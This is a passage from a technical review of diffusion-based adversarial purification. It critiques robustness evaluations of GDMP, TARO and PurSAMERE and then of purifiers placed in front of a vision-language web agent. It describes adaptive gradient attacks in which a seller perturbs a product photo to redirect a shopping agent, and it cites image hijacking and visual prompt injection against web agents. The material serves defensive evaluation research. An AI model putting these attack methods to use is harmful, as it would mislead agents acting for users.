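The input therefore affects the output in two ways. It is the starting point of the denoising, and it enters every later step directly through d. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attack code computed gradients through only the first path. Because the guidance is itself a gradient, PyTorch's default settings also left the guidance's derivative out of that path.

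A single pixel shows how much this can leave out. Suppose each denoising step multiplies the pixel by 0.9 and the guidance removes a tenth of its difference from the input:

$$u_k = 0.9\,u_{k-1} - 0.1\,(u_{k-1} - x) = 0.8\,u_{k-1} + 0.1\,x, \qquad u_0 = x.$$

After 36 steps, the output is almost exactly 0.5x, so the true derivative is 0.5. If the attacker ignores the direct path, the derivative is 0.8 to the power 36, or 0.0003. If the attacker also treats the guidance as a constant, the derivative is 0.9 to the power 36, or 0.02. These errors would not change the derivative's sign with one pixel, but in a real image the two paths can carry different parts of the perturbation, so leaving one out can change the direction of the gradient.

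Kassis and colleagues measured the error in the incomplete gradient on one CIFAR-10 image. At 36 steps, the error was more than 10,000 times as long as the correct gradient, and they called the incomplete gradient essentially meaningless. The incomplete gradient was therefore far too long, unlike in the single-pixel example. This could happen if denoising amplifies some differences that the guidance normally limits. But the measurement does not show how many of the incomplete gradient's signs were wrong.

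The table gives GDMP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The exact gradients include the guidance.

| Gradient | Classifier | What counts as a successful attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the purifier | WideResNet-28-10 | One final run fails | 90.06% |
| BPDA | WideResNet-28-10 | One final run fails | 75.59% |
| Surrogate | WideResNet-28-10 | One final run fails | 24.53% |
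| Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | One final run fails | 19.53% |
| Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | Any of 20 final runs fails | 10.55% |
| BPDA | WideResNet-70-16 | Any of ten runs fails, tested after every step | 27.73% |
| Exact | WideResNet-70-16 | Any of ten runs fails, tested after every step | 7.03% |
| BPDA | WideResNet-70-16 | The majority of ten runs is wrong | 53.52% |
| Exact | WideResNet-70-16 | The majority of ten runs is wrong | 16.80% |

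The largest drop, from 75.59% to 24.53%, came from Lee and Kim's surrogate, a shortened copy of the purifier. Kassis and colleagues attribute the further fall to 19.53% largely to the guidance gradients. The five-point gap is weak evidence for this, because it is only about one and a half standard errors for test sets of 512 and 256 images, and the attacks also differed in other ways. The attack with exact gradients took ten steps and averaged 128 runs per gradient, whereas Lee and Kim generally took 200 steps with 20 runs.

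The surrogate attack still succeeded on most of the images, so its gradients were useful even if they left out the guidance gradients, as Kassis and colleagues state. Errors may have built up less over its shorter loop.

The 7.03% and 19.53% figures are not comparable because they come from different classifiers and use different success rules. The fairest comparison is between BPDA and exact gradients on the larger classifier, where the success rule is the same. Exact gradients lowered accuracy by about 21 points more than BPDA in the worst-case test and 37 points more in the majority vote.

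Guidance may also make the purifier less robust, since keeping the output close to the input can preserve the perturbation too. With the larger CIFAR-10 classifier, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy under the same attack was 39.45%, more than twice GDMP's. However, the two purifiers also use different amounts of noise, and on ImageNet with a vision transformer, DiffPure's accuracy was 32.81% and GDMP's was 32.83%.

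MimicDiffusion's output depends on the input only through guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance gradients computes a derivative of zero. This helps to explain why MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell sharply when Kassis and colleagues included those gradients.

### TARO

In May 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas proposed TARO, a purifier that optimises each image using a diffusion model. One step of its basic version, TARO-2, works as follows.

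1. Make two noisy copies of the current image, one with little noise and one with more.
2. Denoise both. The result from the less noisy copy, $u_f$, keeps more detail but may also keep more of the perturbation. The other result, $u_c$, is smoother.
3. Combine them into a target, $T = u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$.
4. Take a gradient step on the image to reduce its squared distance from T.

With γ at 1.4, the setting in the main tests, the target is 1.4 times the detailed image minus 0.4 times the smooth one, which exaggerates the detail that heavier noise would erase. Most of the tests repeat the step 20 times. A variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained to recognise the perturbations that attacks typically leave.

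TARO-2 had a reported robust accuracy of 88.27% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while the best adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison had 66.01%. But the attack on TARO-2 used what the paper calls a one-step gradient approximation, which fell short of the paper's own standard of differentiating through the whole loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full optimisation on 128 images, TARO-2's robust accuracy was 71.09%, with a standard error of four points, so its lead over adversarial training is no longer clear. TARO-2-AA's robust accuracy in the same test was 87.50%.

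The results for a smaller perturbation budget also cast doubt on the 88.27%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which usually makes attacks harder, TARO-2's robust accuracy was only 69.21%. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother and spread over more of the image. But a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about 2.3/255, so an attacker with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could also use it. The ℓ∞ attack therefore probably missed many adversarial examples within its budget.

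Even the full-loop results may be too high. Score-Opt-O, an earlier optimisation-based purifier, kept 74.22% accuracy under attack in the full-loop test but 64.96% in the paper's main comparison. The settings may have differed, but differentiating through the whole loop evidently doesn't guarantee the strongest attack.

TARO also treats its target T as fixed when it computes the inner gradient, which saves computation. For plain gradient descent, the step is then

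$$x' = x - 2\eta\,(x - T(x)), \qquad J = (1-2\eta)\,I + 2\eta\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}.$$

The attacker needs the derivative of T but no second derivatives of the denoising network. If the attack code also treats T as fixed, as the purifier does, the last term disappears even with `create_graph` enabled. This leaves a multiple of the identity, so PGD gets the same gradient signs as with BPDA as long as η is below 0.5. In TARO-2-AA, the same mistake would leave exactly the identity, because the inner loss is linear in the image once the network outputs are fixed.

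Wesego and Rooshenas checked for this problem by removing the instruction. Robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.27% to 86.51% for TARO-2 and from 86.91% to 85.86% for TARO-2-AA. But the check again used the one-step approximation, and removing the instruction from the purifier's own loss also changes the purifier, because its inner gradient then includes the derivative of T. A better test would leave the purifier's forward pass unchanged and differentiate through T only on the attacker's backward pass, over all 20 steps.

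### PurSAMERE

*PurSAMERE*, from February 2026, avoids the problems of random defences by fixing all its random numbers in advance and assuming that the attacker knows them. The attacker therefore gains nothing by resubmitting an image and doesn't need to average gradients.

The purifier looks for a nearby image that survives noise and denoising with little change. It measures this with the expected reconstruction error:

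$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\|x - D(x+\sigma\xi;\sigma)\|_2^2\big],$$

where D is the denoiser, ξ is Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. For small σ and an image with d colour values, this is approximately

$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\|s(x)\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x),$$

where s is the score. The second term is smallest where the score is zero, which need not be at a peak of probability. The last term favours peaks, because the score changes from positive to negative there.

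The purifier takes one optimisation step at each of 232 decreasing noise levels. It first moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 in the direction that makes R worse, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the image from before this move. This method, called sharpness-aware minimisation, favours broad minima over narrow ones, which may be artefacts of an imperfect score network. Finally, the purifier returns the image to the valid colour range and to within a chosen distance of the input. Each step needs two inner gradients, so one purification needs 464.

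The evaluation used BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the purifier in the backward pass. After 20 attack steps with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the results depended on how far the purifier could move the image.

| Largest ℓ2 distance from the input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

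Extending the attack to 200 steps on 1,000 images left accuracy at 67.9%. This suggests that more steps of the same kind would not help the attack much, but it does not show that BPDA finds the right direction. The rise from 48.17% to 69.08% is also ambiguous, because a purifier that moves the image further may remove more of the perturbation, or it may only weaken the attack by making the identity a worse approximation of the purifier.

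*PurSAMERE* compares its robust accuracy of 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure and 37.65% for ADP. It takes those two figures from *ADBM* and lists them under BPDA with EOT, but *ADBM* attacked DiffPure with exact gradients. Lee and Kim's BPDA attack left DiffPure with 81.45% and ADP with 66.91%. Under comparable attacks, PurSAMERE therefore looks about as robust as ADP and less robust than DiffPure. An attack with exact gradients later halved ADP's figure.

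The paper justifies BPDA by arguing that projection, clipping and the iterative loop make the purifier hard to differentiate. But projection and clipping have usable derivatives almost everywhere, and automatic differentiation can handle the rest of the loop. R squares the score network's output, so its second derivative is generally not zero even if the network is piecewise linear. In the Langevin purifier, by contrast, leaky ReLU hid the curvature.

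None of the main experiments differentiates through the loop, although such an attack would be feasible. Each inner gradient uses four noise samples, so 200 attack steps would require about 370,000 gradients of the score network per image. For comparison, *ADBM*'s attack on DiffPure used 400,000 denoising steps per image. The attack on PurSAMERE would take longer because the attacker has to differentiate each gradient again, but checkpointing would keep memory use manageable.

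Accuracy under the deterministic attack in *PurSAMERE* is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, although the paper calls it a reliable lower bound. Fixing the random numbers removes one source of error, but the attack's gradient leaves out all 232 steps. RayS would be a useful check because it uses only the predicted label and no gradients, and the fixed seeds would give it consistent answers.

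## Diffusion purifiers in front of web agents

The purifiers in the earlier experiments protected image classifiers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put diffusion purifiers in front of a web agent, an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. Their attack, which uses exact gradients and averages over the purifier's noise, lowered the accuracy of their main purifier from 87.5% to 57.5%. They also checked whether the attack had run long enough and whether it grew stronger with a larger budget.

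### Choosing one product out of five

The agent is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. It receives a shop page of 960 × 540 pixels with a product name in the search box. Below the box are five cards, each with a photograph, a number, a price and a rating. The agent has to give the number of the card that shows the named product. Its answer is the digit with the highest score, so the task is effectively five-class classification. Without an attack or a purifier, the agent is right on 93% of pages, compared with 20% for random guessing.

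The attacker is a seller who wants the agent to pick a particular wrong card and can change only the photograph on that card, which covers about 6% of the page. In the main experiments, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. People can see such a change, but two annotators recognised the products in the altered photographs at least as well as in clean ones.

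The five-product page comes from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026). The attack alters one product photograph by at most 8/255 so that the model's attention concentrates on it. Four open models then chose the attacker's product in 83.7% of trials on average, compared with 20.7% when the photograph was unaltered. All five products fitted the user's request, so the attack only had to change which suitable product the model preferred, whereas Lin and colleagues' pages have only one correct card.

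Seip and Hein considered diffusion purifiers too slow for an interactive agent and tested JPEG compression instead, using one of their prompts. Compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 87% to 23%, but an attack that took the compression into account raised it to 41%.

### Purifying a page in tiles

The diffusion model behind these purifiers works on images of 256 × 256 pixels. Shrinking the whole page to that size would leave each product photograph about 47 pixels wide and make small text illegible. Lin and colleagues tested the effect on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Purifying shrunken images lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 35.7 points. The same four-step purifier at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points, although this figure relies on a vote over 20 purification runs. On shop pages, the drops were 16.5 points with shrunken images and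 3.0 points at full resolution.

To keep the full resolution, they cut the page into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. A new tile starts every 224 pixels, so neighbouring tiles share a strip 32 pixels wide, and a shop page needs about 15 tiles. The purifier cleans each tile and then blends them:

$$g(x)_p = \sum_j w_j(p)\, g_j(x)_p, \qquad \sum_j w_j(p) = 1 .$$

Here $g_j(x)_p$ is the value that tile j gives to pixel p, and the weights $w_j$ fade from one tile to the next across the shared strip. The weights do not depend on the image, so the blend does not obstruct the attacker's gradient. Tiling predates this study. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes GrIDPure, which also uses overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and repeats a light denoising several times.

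The main purifier, DC-4, is a four-step version of the method in *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which adds more noise to some regions of an image than to others. DC-4 uses a noise level of 0.4 in the 15% of the page where the agent's vision network responds most strongly, and 0.2 elsewhere. On DiffPure's noise schedule, a level of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 92/255 per colour value. This is only 1.4 times the attacker's budget, whereas DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 was more than five times the budget used there.

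A variant, DC-4+, raises the lower level to 0.3. G@0.2 uses a level of 0.2 everywhere and denoises in two steps. The other two purifiers adjust the amount of noise to the input. SSNI estimates a level for each tile, and DiffCAP applies a stopping rule based on the image's features.

One run of DC-4 on a shop page takes about a second, compared with 46 seconds for the original 200-step loop. The agent averages its scores over four runs, so a decision takes about four seconds instead of three minutes. This partly answers Seip and Hein's objection about speed.

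### The attack through every tile

Lin and colleagues first consider a grey-box attacker, who knows the agent's model but not the purifier. For each page, they compute eight altered photographs using the undefended agent. Five contain only smooth changes, and three are designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. They score a defence on each page by its accuracy against the most effective of the eight. This transfer attack does not test what an attacker could achieve with the purifier's gradient.

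The adaptive attack starts from a grey-box photograph and takes 60 PGD steps on the page that the evaluator will use. It raises the score of one chosen wrong card, k, so it lowers a loss instead of raising one:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t - \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\nabla_{\delta}\big[-\log P(k \mid g(x+\delta_t;\omega_i))\big]\right)\right).$$

The perturbation δ is zero outside the attacker's photograph, P is the probability the agent assigns to card k, and each ω is a fresh draw of the purifier's noise. The step size α is ε/8 for the first 40 steps and ε/16 after that.

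The attack on the diffusion purifiers computes exact gradients through the tile blend and every denoising step. Gradient checkpointing keeps memory use manageable, as it did for Du and colleagues. Only the JPEG defence needs BPDA, which approximates the gradient.

The attack produces one unrestricted perturbation and one smooth one. The reported accuracy is the worst case over these two and the grey-box photograph, tested with fresh noise. Retesting DC-4, DC-4+ and G@0.2 with 32 fresh runs changed their accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so chance failures of the kind Du and colleagues warned about explain little of these results.

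| Defence | Pages | Accuracy without the adaptive attack | Accuracy with it | 95% interval with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0–70.0% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| G@0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3–63.3% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 1.7–16.7% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 5.0–20.0% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 10.0–50.0% |
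| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.0–25.0% |

Both columns measure accuracy under attack, but the first uses only the grey-box photographs. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell by another 30 points for DC-4 and 34 for G@0.2. The results for SSNI and DiffCAP are much less certain because, with only 20 pages, each page changes accuracy by five points.

The adaptive attacker has an unrealistic advantage, because a real seller would not know which other products will appear on the page. But the attack is also short, using 120 purification runs per perturbation (60 steps with two noise draws each), compared with 4,000 per image for the attack on DiffPure in *ADBM*.

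### Whether 60 steps are enough

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist for evaluators, recommends doubling the number of attack steps. If this finds more adversarial examples, the attack had not converged, and the evaluator should add steps until the success rate levels off. Lin and colleagues went further on 20 web pages, continuing the attack to 180 steps with smaller step sizes and then running another 100 APGD steps from a fresh start.

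DC-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, and G@0.2's fell from 95.0% to 80.0%. The attack on G@0.2 had therefore not converged after 60 steps, so the 50.8% in the table is too high. The size of the error is unknown because the check has no third measurement to show whether accuracy had levelled off.

The starting accuracies are also far above the 57.5% and 50.8% measured on 60 pages. If DC-4's true accuracy under the attack were 57.5%, a random set of 20 pages would give 19 or more correct answers only about once in 4,000 times. The check may have used pages on which the first attack had mostly failed, or it may have scored fewer perturbations per page. In the first case, if G@0.2 lost a similar share of all the pages on which it had withstood the first attack, its accuracy would fall from 50.8% to about 43%.

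The small change for DC-4 is encouraging but weak evidence of convergence. On 20 pages, 2.5 points is half a page, which is possible because the scores average over repeated decisions. The published 95% interval runs from −7.5 to 0 points, but it comes from resampling the same 20 pages and can't reflect failures that none of them showed. Even if no page had changed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the longer attack's success rate on such pages would still be 14%.

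Averaging over eight noise draws per step instead of two made little difference at the end of the longer attack. G@0.2's accuracy was unchanged, and DC-4's fell by 2.5 points. The extra success against G@0.2 therefore probably came from the additional steps or the new start, whose effects the check does not separate.

Lin and colleagues report neither check for DC-4+, which has the highest accuracy in the table. Its stronger noise may remove more of the perturbation, but may also make the gradient less useful to a short attack. The 23-point lead over DC-4 can't count as a gain in robustness unless it persists under a longer attack.

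### A budget of 128/255

In the other check, Lin and colleagues repeated the unrestricted attack on ten pages at four budgets to see whether it improved as the budget grew. An attack that does not improve with a larger budget is one of the five symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

| Budget | DC-4 | G@0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

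The large drop for both purifiers at 128/255 shows that the gradients carry useful information, because an attack with no usable direction would be unlikely to cause it. Some gradient masking could remain, since a partly misleading gradient can also succeed when the perturbation budget is this large.

For an ordinary classifier, 30% or 35% accuracy at this budget would need an explanation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that a change of half the colour range can turn any image solid grey, so a classifier can do no better than guess. With five equally common answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

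This limit does not apply directly to the shop page, because the attacker cannot change the right product's photograph. Turning the wrong product's photograph grey would not help the attacker much. When Lin and colleagues blanked out a wrong product's photograph, the undefended agent still chose correctly on 93.5% of pages. An attacker who could change the wrong photograph without limit could replace it with a genuine photograph of the requested product, but the page would then have two suitable cards, and an agent with no preference between them would pick the original half the time. Scores of 30% and 35% are below that 50%, so they are compatible with a working attack even though they are well above zero.

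The results at smaller budgets are harder to interpret. Tripling the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 did not lower DC-4's accuracy and lowered G@0.2's by only five points. The purifiers may remove perturbations of this size almost completely, leaving only the errors the agent would make without an attack. The attack may also be failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy on the same ten pages without an attack would help separate these explanations, but the published check does not include it.

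The check uses ten pages, which gives a standard error of about 14 points at 75% accuracy, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. It also omits 64/255, the budget used in the main experiments. It would be more informative to include that budget, use all 60 pages and run the same attacks on the undefended agent for comparison. The 2019 checklist also recommends repeating the attack with the purifier's noise fixed.

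### What the study concludes and which attacks it leaves out

Lin and colleagues conclude that a purifier for agents should work at full resolution, without trying to estimate where the perturbation is or how strong it is. Removing DC-4's map of important regions changed its grey-box accuracy by only 3.3 points, within the margin of error. SSNI kept 56.7% on all 60 pages, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy. SSNI's estimate rose by only about 1% on the tiles with a smoothly altered photograph, so it added too little noise.

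They also ask future work to test purifiers against attackers who know the defence, to publish both checks, and to compare each purifier with simple transformations that reduce clean accuracy no more than it does. DC-4 did well in that last comparison. Against the photographs designed to survive web processing, it kept 85.0%, while JPEG, added noise and coarser colours kept at most 40.0%. But this comparison, the one between SSNI and fixed noise, and the finding that four denoising steps work as well as 200 are all based on grey-box attacks. The adaptive attack did not cover the 200-step purifier or the study's second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

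The test ends when the agent chooses a card, but a real agent takes several steps, and the page may change between them. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) optimise one image over many rearranged versions of a page and count an attack as successful only if the browser carries out the attacker's action. Their attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average over 2,250 tasks, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack. They tested three agent-level defences, which had little effect. Lin and colleagues' account of that work lists no diffusion purifier among the defences.

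*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes image perturbations that make shopping agents ignore a price limit, with success rates of around 80% when the attacker knows the model. Lin and colleagues' pages also show prices, but the agent only has to identify the product.

An attacker can also write instructions on the page for the agent to follow. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) collects 360 such pages and rewrites the instructions in response to each defence. There is little reason to expect a purifier to stop this attack, because one that keeps small text legible for the agent will also keep the attacker's text legible.
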